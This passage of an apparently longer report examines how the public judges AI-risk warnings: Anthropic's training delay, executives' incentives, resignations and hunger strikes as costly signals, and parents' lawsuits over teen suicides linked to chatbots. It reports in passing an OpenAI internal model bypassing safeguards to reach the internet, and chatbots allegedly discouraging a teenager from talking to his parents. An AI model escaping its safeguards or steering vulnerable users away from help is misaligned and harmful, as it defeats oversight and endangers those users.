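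The group wants a much longer pause, which gives it a reason to play down a short one. But it praised the 14-day wait and admitted that the two-to-three-day figure is slightly low, which makes deliberate understatement less likely.

The six-week delay can be fair evidence that Amodei means what he says, because Anthropic could lose customers to a rival during that time, even if the world gained almost no extra safety. A voter who hears that the delay gained only "two to three days" might conclude that it was a stunt, but that figure bears on whether the measure works rather than on whether Amodei is sincere.

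Investors did not behave as if the cost were large. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and were up 15.9% by the close (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The announcement may not explain the rise, because the company had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, after raising $81 billion, and rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. If the announcement did please investors, Amodei gained from it, although he could hardly have counted on that beforehand.

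Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Days before the company's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

Much of the press gave the company's explanation prominence. CNN's report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), put the stated purpose in its headline. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news alongside an essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the same day, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. A listener might find a warning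 from two rivals more convincing than a warning from one, since each risks losing ground to the other, or might suspect that both companies want the competitors behind them to slow down. No pollster seems to have asked the public about Anthropic's delay in the days that followed.

### Who would gain from Amodei's rules

The reaction to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in September 2026, had been more personal. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) said he must be the most annoying chief executive in the country and introduced him as "the effective altruist", a reference to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Chinese business column 锦缎 (2026), in *阿莫迪的响指*, focused on money. It argued that Anthropic's growth was slowing ahead of its share sale, and that the essay presented this awkward slowdown as an act of courage. But the column also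 accepted the safety argument, and noted that Amodei had admitted to milder incidents of AI misbehaviour at Anthropic. It said that the danger was probably real and that the leading companies probably also wanted to make their lead permanent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks no one can read such an essay neutrally, because readers see in it what they already believed about Amodei, whether that he is responsible or that he is a huckster. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would have the government require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. In the terms of Eagly and colleagues, Karpf clears Amodei of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias. Someone who has spent years building a company on the belief that careful people can make AI safely may hold that belief honestly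 and still struggle to notice if it is wrong.

The objection fits some proposals better than others. Anthropic had already agreed to admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees, so a law requiring this would mostly burden its rivals. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent if the industry paid them, or effective if it didn't pay them well. Export controls on chips, which Amodei also supports, would hold back Chinese competitors. Some of his other positions are hard to explain by capture alone. His November essay asks for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable new model to help build the next. This would slow the leading company most, and that may well be Anthropic. He also opposes weakening companies' legal liability and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second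 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points despite distrusting the company's overall strategy.

### Building what they warn about

*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes the company as being in an impossible position. The paradox is easy for a non-specialist to see: if Amodei thinks AI could be catastrophic, why is he building it? Some people conclude that he doesn't believe his warnings, while others think he does and is reckless.

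In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI will come whatever Anthropic does, and that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also says that a careful company at the front can change how others behave, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices.

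Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year, though governments and outside researchers were also pressing for such frameworks. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy.

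Even a careful AI company is still competing with the others. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's "top" is far from safe enough. CA23 predicts that the company will have less than a month's lead to use for safety work when it matters most. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

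The history of OpenAI and Anthropic also weakens the argument that someone else would build powerful AI anyway. OpenAI's founders feared that Google would develop it first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Each group could truthfully say that others were already building the technology, but each also gave the others another reason to hurry. The argument is stronger when applied to China, because no American company can stop China by staying out. Lifland would answer that the United States should first pause and try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

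The warnings could still be true. Suppose Amodei thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic closes and 12% if it carries on. He could then sincerely warn people while continuing to build AI. That he keeps building is therefore weak evidence that he doubts the danger, and better evidence that he believes his company reduces it or that he values what the company brings him. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence would convince it.

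A listener has more reason to doubt that Anthropic makes the world safer than that AI could be catastrophic. Many scientists with no shares in an AI company, including Yoshua Bengio, also warn of catastrophe, whereas the claim about Anthropic comes mainly from people whose careers and fortunes depend on it.

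## What resigning, making sacrifices and changing one's mind add

An employee who resigns from an AI company to criticise it gives up at least some of the interest that makes people suspicious of Altman and Amodei. A few former employees have also risked most of their savings, and Hinton and Bengio have admitted to misjudging how soon their research could become dangerous. Such acts might persuade people by making the speaker seem more honest or the argument seem stronger.

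### Why people believe those who pay a price

A costly signal is an act that people believe because someone insincere would lose too much by doing it. Suppose a man could earn $200,000 from books and speeches by pretending to think AI is dangerous. He would sign an open letter, which costs nothing, but he would not give up $1 million in shares, because that would leave him $800,000 worse off. If someone does give up the shares, listeners can therefore be fairly sure that he did not do it for the book and speech income, provided there was no hidden reward, such as a better job elsewhere.

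In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that natural selection favoured learners who checked whether speakers acted on their words. People learn much of what they know from others, so liars can mislead them. In his example, someone says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe and then eats it, which he would not do if he thought it was poisonous. By this account, the act does not have to be a sacrifice for a sincere speaker, as long as someone with a different belief would avoid it. Henrich drew on experiments in which children gave more to charity after watching an adult give than after hearing an adult praise giving.

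Henrich mainly wanted to explain how religions spread, including through martyrs. But people have died for faiths that contradict one another, so at least some of them were sincere and wrong. A man who eats a mushroom to show that it is safe also tests his claim, because he will fall ill if he is wrong. An engineer who resigns over AI shows that she believes her warning, but her resignation does not test whether it is correct.

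### The Mark Lynas experiment

A conversion narrative is a speaker's account of how they came to reject a view they once held. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, campaigned against genetically modified crops, then told a farming conference in 2013 that he supported them. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) used video of his talk to test whether such a story persuades people and why.

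In spring 2017, 727 American adults each watched one of three clips of Lynas. In a 90-second clip, he simply made the case for the crops, saying for example that they need less insecticide and benefit farmers in poor countries. In another clip of about the same length, he first described his old beliefs, such as that the crops needed more chemicals, and then explained why he now considered them myths. In the third, which ran more than three minutes, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had relied on science when arguing about climate change, realised that his campaign against the crops was anti-scientific, and began to read the research.

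The viewers then answered five questions about modified food, including whether they would eat it and whether they would support a ban on growing the crops. They also rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his arguments on seven-point scales. Compared with plain advocacy, each conversion clip raised the perceived strength of the arguments by 0.28 points. The short clip raised his credibility by 0.02 points and the long one by 0.13, but neither increase was statistically significant. Lyons and colleagues estimated that stronger-seeming arguments improved attitudes to modified food by 0.15 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, while credibility contributed about 0.01. These estimates are based on the 597 people with complete data.

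The usual explanation is that listeners trust a convert because changing sides requires sacrifice. Lyons and colleagues recount two older studies that support this. Dutton found in 1973 that people put more trust in speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position. Levine and Valle found in 1975 that people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drinking. The Lynas experiment instead suggests that a convert persuades by presenting the audience's objections as beliefs he once held and then answering them. Lynas's long explanation of how he had changed his mind did not make his case seem stronger.

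But the experiment was a weak test of the usual explanation. Even in the plain-advocacy group, 54% thought that Lynas had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% in the other two. Every clip also introduced him as the author of books on climate change, so all three groups saw an environmentalist taking a position they might not have expected, which could have made him more credible in every group. No group saw Lynas rebut the same myths without saying that he had once believed them, so the benefit may have come from the rebuttals rather than the conversion.

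The evidence about argument strength has problems too. Viewers rated the arguments after giving their own opinions, and one of the rating questions was whether an argument had made them feel confident about the crops. People who already liked the crops would have rated the arguments highly for that reason.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, Lyons said that people who saw a conversion message viewed genetically modified food more favourably. But the published coefficients imply a total improvement of only about 0.08 points for the short conversion clip and 0.13 for the long one. With about 200 people per clip, chance could produce differences of that size.

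The result may not carry over to AI. Lynas came to accept the scientific consensus and support a technology, whereas Hinton and Bengio came to fear one, on a question that divides experts. Only 8% of the viewers said they knew a lot about modified crops, though, and many people are in a similar position on AI. Someone who has changed their mind about AI would probably do better to explain what was wrong with the old view than to rely on the drama of having changed.

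### Admitting doubts about one's own work

*No harm in being self-corrective* describes two experiments on how people see researchers who question their own findings. In the first, 337 German speakers read an interview with a fictional psychologist. He either admitted that he now doubted one of his past studies because of its weaknesses, or insisted that it had none. Admitting doubt raised ratings of his integrity and benevolence by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale. It had no significant effect on his perceived expertise or on whether readers would believe his future findings.

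The second experiment added a group who read no comment from the researcher on how reliable his findings were. This group rated his integrity and benevolence at 4.79, compared with 4.23 when he called his findings definite and 5.00 when he called them preliminary. The difference between 4.79 and 5.00 was not statistically significant. *No harm in being self-corrective* is therefore better evidence that people distrust a scientist who denies any doubt than that they trust one more for admitting it.

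Promising to work differently had a clearer benefit. Another invented researcher scored 4.03 when he refused to adopt reforms such as sharing his data, 4.38 when he was undecided and 4.98 when he intended to adopt them. The participants were mostly well-educated volunteers judging psychologists, and the admissions were much milder than that of a scientist who says his life's work may help to kill everyone.

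Admitting a mistake can also make a speaker look less competent. In a 2016 experiment by Hendriks and others, readers rated a science blogger who corrected an error higher on integrity and benevolence but lower on expertise. Lyons and colleagues combined honesty and expertise into a single credibility score, so a similar gain and loss for Lynas could have cancelled out.

### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI until December 2020. She and several colleagues had submitted a conference paper on the risks of large language models, including racial bias, and Google asked her to withdraw it. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agreed on this but disagreed about what followed. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had offered to resign and the company had accepted. Gebru had set conditions for complying and said she would otherwise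 arrange a date to leave. She did not regard this as resigning. She told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she found an email in her personal account and was "definitely fired".

By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called Timnit Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship", according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff in a memo, which Gebru called "dehumanizing" (VentureBeat, *Timnit Gebru*).

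If Gebru resigned, she sacrificed a senior job rather than accept Google's decision about her paper. If Google fired her, she did not choose that loss, though she had knowingly risked a confrontation, and her departure would reveal more about how Google treated internal critics. Either version is good evidence that she meant what she wrote.

Neither version shows that the paper was right. Dean objected that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on how to reduce the harms it described. A reader would have to compare the paper with that research to judge his objection. The petition does not show that the paper was right either, because an employee could object to how Google had treated Gebru without having any view on language models.

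### Geoffrey Hinton

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Readers could easily conclude that he had sacrificed his job to expose his employer.

Hinton rejected the second half of that story at once. In a tweet quoted in WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, he wrote that he had left to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. He also wanted to say good things about Google, and thought people would find them "much more credible" once he had left (The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*). Leaving does make a speaker's praise more believable, as well as his criticism. Hinton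 did later criticise Google, and CBS News reported that he seemed particularly disappointed when it reversed its position on military uses of AI.

Hinton's resignation from Google was a smaller sacrifice than it looked. In a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire. He was making more mistakes when he programmed. He chose the date so that he could speak freely at a conference, though Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety. He had joined the company at 65 to earn enough to provide for a son with learning difficulties, and had earned it by the time he left.

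His resignation was therefore a weak costly signal, but it reduced a conflict of interest. In 2023, he said that while Google paid him, he could not discuss AI safety without worrying about the company's business. In 2025, he said he could have spoken while he worked there, but that people in big companies censor themselves because it feels wrong to damage their employer. Both accounts give listeners a reason to expect him to be franker after leaving.

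Hinton's change of mind is more informative than his resignation, because he explained what caused it. 23ABC's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers* reports that he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In the 2025 interview, he described a "eureka month or two" in which ChatGPT came out and Google's PaLM system explained why a joke was funny, which he had always regarded as a test of real understanding.

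He had also been studying whether language models could run on analogue hardware, which would use less energy, and this made him appreciate an advantage of digital systems. Thousands of identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then average the strengths of their connections, so every copy gains what the others learned. People have to share knowledge through speech, at perhaps 100 bits a sentence. A non-specialist can follow this argument, but would find it much harder to judge whether faster sharing will make AI more intelligent than people, or whether such a system would be dangerous.

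The sharpest objection to Hinton was that he spoke too late. Meredith Whittaker had organised protests at Google against a military contract and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, and the company says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he had shown no solidarity when Gebru and others took real risks much earlier in their careers. She also objected to his saying on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own.

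Hinton could not honestly have warned in 2020 that superintelligence might arrive soon, because he did not yet believe it. He did speak about other dangers, saying in a 2021 speech that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than the prospect of robots taking over. But this does not answer Whittaker's complaint that he failed to support colleagues who raised other concerns. Her complaint is a reason to think less of his courage in 2020, or to pay more attention to Gebru, but not to doubt his argument about digital networks.

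Hinton's resignation made news around the world but had no obvious lasting effect on public opinion. In YouGov's polls, Americans were no more concerned about extinction in November 2023 than they had been the month before he left.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio also changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT's release, but he did not resign from a position to say so. In May 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In July he told a Senate hearing that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could arrive within two decades or possibly a few years.

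In a blog post that August, Bengio wrote that researchers struggle to accept that their work could be catastrophic because they want to feel good about it, and that he too had looked away from the danger. Listeners may find his admission convincing because it is embarrassing. The same desire is also a plausible explanation of why other AI researchers remain unworried. But critics can explain his change of mind psychologically too, for example by saying that ChatGPT shocked him and he overreacted. LeCun saw the same systems and did not change his mind, so listeners still have to ask which of them interpreted the systems correctly.

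Bengio later changed his work as well as his opinion. In June 2025, he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In the German experiments' terms, he both criticised his past work and committed to doing something different. This is good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, though he remained a professor with a secure reputation and did not have to risk his livelihood.

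A change of mind is weaker evidence of sincerity when it serves the speaker's interests. In the 2025 interview, Hinton said that Altman had once suggested AI would probably kill everyone but was now telling people not to worry too much. Hinton suspected that Altman was seeking money and power rather than truth. That may be unfair, since Altman could have become more optimistic for good reasons. But his new position suits a company selling AI, so the change does little to show that he is sincere.

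### Daniel Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo faced a larger and more clearly defined loss than Hinton. He worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. The company's exit terms required departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's wealth.

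Vox reported the terms in May 2024, which caused a scandal. Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

The happy ending does not weaken his refusal much as a signal, because he had good reason to expect the loss when he refused. The refusal shows that he cared a great deal about being free to criticise OpenAI, but not how dangerous AI is. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, but someone who put it at 20% might have refused the terms too. His forecasts are a better test of his judgement. He now leads the AI Futures Project, the group that estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay, and it publishes predictions that people can compare with events.

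OpenAI's terms also made it harder to interpret the silence of other former employees. Some could have stayed silent because they had signed them, so before May 2024, an outsider could have been wrong to take the small number of complaints as evidence that the company wasn't reckless.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism over risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish those who went public when other channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they mostly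 covered illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated.

Anonymous signatures are harder to check and signers risk less by giving them, but fear of retaliation is a good reason to want anonymity, particularly in a letter about retaliation. The proposal also depends less on the signatories being right than a proposal for a pause does. Someone who thinks their fears are exaggerated can still want employees to be able to report them, so that regulators can find out whether they are justified.

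Other people left OpenAI over safety at about the same time, including Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist. Hinton, who had taught him, said in the 2025 interview that he thought safety was the reason, but that Sutskever never discussed what had happened inside the company. The interviewer, Steven Bartlett, drew a stronger conclusion: "He knows something that I don't know." Many listeners probably reason the same way, and an insider may well know something alarming. But if he gives no details when he resigns, listeners can't tell what he knows or whether outside experts would also find it alarming. Sutskever also may not have sacrificed much by leaving, because investors gave his new company billions of dollars. His colleague Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he resigned, and soon had a new job at Anthropic.

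### Hunger strikes

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company agreed to their demands.

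A long hunger strike is strong evidence of sincerity because the striker suffers whatever the audience thinks. The strikers plainly believed that the danger was urgent. But they did not work for the companies, so their fast did not suggest that they had seen secret evidence, as an insider's resignation might. A passer-by could admire their commitment and still think they had misunderstood the technology, or could find the act so extreme that it cast doubt on their judgement. Polls on AI do not show which reaction was more common.

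Trazzi's demand of Hassabis was easier to assess than the danger of AI. A promise to stop if its rivals also stopped would put DeepMind at little disadvantage if they refused, and would remove the excuse that it could not stop alone. People could agree with this without deciding how likely AI is to cause extinction, though they might still doubt that anyone could verify that every company had stopped.

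### Resignations in 2026

Two employees who resigned from AI companies in February 2026 explained their decisions very differently. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He planned to study poetry and said it was hard to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure. His resignation was a sign of sincere distress, but it gave readers little to check. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and wrote in the *New York Times* that advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Readers could learn more from her resignation because they could examine her argument and watch what OpenAI did next.

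Google's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon led to another departure. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes asking influential people to take a public stand and says nearly all declined. Jeff Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. The researcher also asked him to use his influence against Google's deal, but does not think he did.

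Dean and Hassabis had pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. A first-person account of the resignation, published in Transformer, argues that a pledge should bind people "even when it is personally costly", and that Dean should have threatened to leave. This applies Henrich's test in reverse. Signing the pledge required little sacrifice, so Dean's response to the deal was the first real test of whether he meant it.

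The author admits to guessing that Dean made no such threat, reasoning that the contract would otherwise contain at least some binding limits. Dean could have objected in private and lost, or decided that he would have more influence if he stayed. The author replies that the pledge would bind Dean even then. That is a fair point about keeping one's word, but whether Dean broke the pledge depends on what Google's AI does for the Pentagon, and the contract is classified.

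## What personal stories of harm add

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months confiding in chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Matthew and Maria Raine lost their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025, and then found that he had talked about suicide at length with ChatGPT. Unlike Kokotajlo, who chose to risk his shares, the parents did not choose their losses, so the losses are not costly signals. But few listeners would doubt the parents' sincerity, and their stories may persuade people in ways that a resignation does not.

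### How a story persuades

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a state in which a reader's attention, imagination and feelings focus on the story's events. They proposed that absorbed readers raise fewer objections, experience the events almost as if they had been there, and grow attached to the people involved. Transportation fits neither of the two routes in Petty and Cacioppo's theory, because an absorbed reader pays close attention but does not weigh arguments.

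In the first experiment, 97 students read a true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient killed in a shopping mall. Some saw it laid out as a newspaper report and others as a short story. They then gave their views on matters the story only implied, such as how often such killings happen and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised. The half who were more absorbed in the story thought violence was more common, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index combining two eight-option questions. Presenting the story as fact or fiction made no reliable difference.

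Green and Brock checked whether some readers found the story more absorbing because they already saw the world as violent. They measured 50 students' beliefs several weeks before the students read the story, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment, they asked some readers of a different story to look for words that a fourth-grader would not understand. This made the readers less absorbed and less inclined to adopt the beliefs the story implied.

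Green and Brock did not directly show that absorbed readers argue back less. They asked students to list their thoughts, but could not sort reactions such as "Horrifying" into agreement and disagreement. Later research supports the idea. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, cite a meta-analysis in which stories met less resistance than other messages, even when the stories were obviously meant to persuade.

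Green and Appel describe mixed results from comparisons of how well stories and statistics persuade. In one meta-analysis, statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. They also cite research in which stories made people think less about arguments. A story may therefore help a speaker with weak arguments, while a speaker with strong arguments may do better to present them plainly. Most of this evidence is about health, advertising and social issues rather than AI.

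The story of the killing also shows how a single case can mislead people. One killing is almost no evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are in general, but in three experiments, readers who were absorbed in the story were more in favour of restricting these patients. A warning that the case is unusual may not prevent this. Green and Appel describe an experiment in which researchers told some readers that a story about a school dropout was not typical, and the story still influenced their beliefs about why students drop out.

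### Respect from opponents

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) found that people respected opponents more for citing personal experience than for citing facts. In one experiment, 177 people read about opponents on taxes, coal and guns, some of whom had formed their views from facts and others from something that had happened to them, such as losing a job. Respect averaged 4.90 for those who cited experience and 4.46 for those who cited facts. Yet when the researchers asked 251 people what would make them respect someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue, 56% mentioned facts and 21% personal experience.

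Kubin and colleagues explain this in two steps. A listener who disagrees can answer a statistic with another statistic, but will find it hard to deny that a stray bullet hit someone's daughter, so the experience seems truer than a statistic. The speaker then seems more rational, because anyone would want to avoid such harm, and people respect opponents who seem rational. In a test of this explanation, people doubted facts most when an opponent on a moral issue presented them. Experience had no advantage when people already agreed with the speaker, or when they disagreed about something trivial such as blenders.

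The experience also had to be relevant. On gun policy, respect averaged 5.19 for opponents with a relevant experience, 4.40 for those with facts and 4.29 for those who had suffered an unrelated harm, bankruptcy. People gave more respect to an opponent who had suffered personally (5.08) than to one whose friend or relative had suffered (4.66) or one who had only read about a case (4.21). A bereaved parent would probably get respect near the top of that range, since losing a child also harms the parent.

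Scientists were respected almost as much as people who had suffered harm. On immigration, respect averaged 4.64 for a layperson who had suffered harm, 4.46 for a scientist citing their own research and 4.04 for a layperson citing facts. If this carries over to AI, Bengio would lose little respect by citing his research instead of a personal experience of harm, but a campaigner citing Bengio's research would lose more.

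Kubin and colleagues chose not to study persuasion, so their experiments do not show that a story of harm changes anyone's position. A senator could listen to Garcia with respect and still vote against the bill she supports. The more likely benefit of her story is that people who would have dismissed a statistic will listen to her.

### Researchers with a personal stake

Some scientists study a problem because it affects them. *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested whether this makes the public trust such scientists more, using two German experiments with 621 people. In the first, participants read a proposal by an invented researcher, Dr. Lohr, to study how people treat queer employees at work. Lohr claimed either to be homosexual and personally affected by the research, or to be neither. Trust averaged 4.92 out of 6 when Lohr claimed to be affected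 and 4.66 when Lohr did not.

The gain came from people who already had favourable attitudes to LGBTQ issues. Those with less favourable attitudes trusted the two versions of Lohr about equally, but expected the affected researcher's findings to be less credible. The split was clearer in the second experiment, which was about attitudes to vegans. People who viewed veganism favourably trusted a vegan researcher more than a non-vegan one, while people who viewed it unfavourably trusted the vegan less. The unfavourable group also became more critical of the whole field, although Lohr had not yet produced any results.

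An AI researcher whose child had died after using a chatbot might therefore gain trust among people already worried about AI and lose it among enthusiasts. Since most Americans are worried, the gains could outweigh the losses. But the participants were mostly women and mostly well educated, and the topics were much more closely tied to identity than AI is for most people. A parent like Garcia also differs from a researcher because nobody expects her to be neutral.

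Revealing milder personal details makes little difference. *When science communication gets personal* (Altenmüller, 2022) reports small and mixed effects across eleven studies. In six online experiments with 2,431 people, researchers who revealed something about themselves seemed slightly warmer but less competent, and their findings seemed no more credible overall. Another experiment, with 480 people in a science museum, cast doubt on whether such disclosures matter in practice. *The effects of self-disclosure and gender* (2024) found that people liked a climate scientist more after a personal disclosure than after a political one, but concluded that disclosure was unlikely to change the scientist's credibility much. Bengio often mentions his children and grandson when he explains why he speaks out. On this evidence, mentioning them probably makes him more likable but doesn't make his warnings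 more believable.

### Megan Garcia and the Raine family

Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused her son's death. The companies argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). The judge also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025.

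On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee, along with another mother who used a pseudonym. Raine said that ChatGPT had at first helped Adam with homework, then became a confidant that discouraged him from talking to his parents. Garcia said that a chatbot had acted as her son's romantic partner and had not told him to seek help from a person when he confided in it. She also said that the company was withholding some of his last messages as trade secrets.

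Senators from both parties responded with sympathy, as Kubin and colleagues' findings would suggest. But this was a weak test of those findings, because the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, and its Democrats had been attacking technology companies for years.

Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on terms that are not public, and she formally ended the case in October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that same month, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The settlement does not show whether Garcia was right about what caused her son's death.

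Other families have sued AI companies. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother's suit against OpenAI over her daughter's death, and Washenko's *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported another in June. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's claim that Google's Gemini, on a school laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession".

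### What the parents can and cannot establish

Parents can describe how their child changed and what they knew at the time. The saved conversation is the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and other people can check it. However, lawyers choose which passages to quote. OpenAI answered the Raines in November 2025 that their complaint took messages out of context, that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Even if all of this is true, the chatbot could have responded dangerously at other moments. A complete record could show whether its safeguards failed.

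It is harder to show that the chatbot caused a death. Suicide usually has several causes, and a parent cannot know what would have happened if the child had never used the product.

Parents also cannot tell a legislator how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million of its about 800 million weekly users. The figure shows that many people in crisis talk to the chatbot, but not how often it makes them worse or better. The number of lawsuits doesn't show this either, because people whom a chatbot has helped have no reason to sue. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different chatbots, or none.

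A single case can sometimes show that a rule would not have been enough. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Sewell knew he was not talking to a real person, and that a notice above his chats reminded him that everything the characters said was made up. A law that only required chatbots to disclose that they are machines would therefore probably not have protected him. But his case can't show that a stronger rule would work well for other children. An alert to parents, for example, might save one teenager but endanger another whose parents are violent.

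### Laws and bills

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Families can sue if a violation injures them. Garcia had campaigned for the bill. California's legislature passed it a few days before the Senate hearing, so the hearing can't have won it many votes, but her lawsuit and the news of Adam's death came before the final vote.

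On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it could amount to a complete ban for minors. Supporters of both bills could point to the same deaths, so the stories were not a reason to choose one bill over the other.

In Congress, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 to let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The bill would have written into federal law a rule similar to the one Garcia's judge had partly accepted. A month later, Hawley and another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The ban fits Sewell's case better than Adam's because Character.AI was built for companionship, while ChatGPT is a general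 assistant. A court might have to decide whether the ban covered ChatGPT.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to draft a proposal for overriding state AI laws, but told them to exempt laws that protect children. The parents' stories may have contributed to that exemption, though politicians rarely want to oppose child protection even without such stories.

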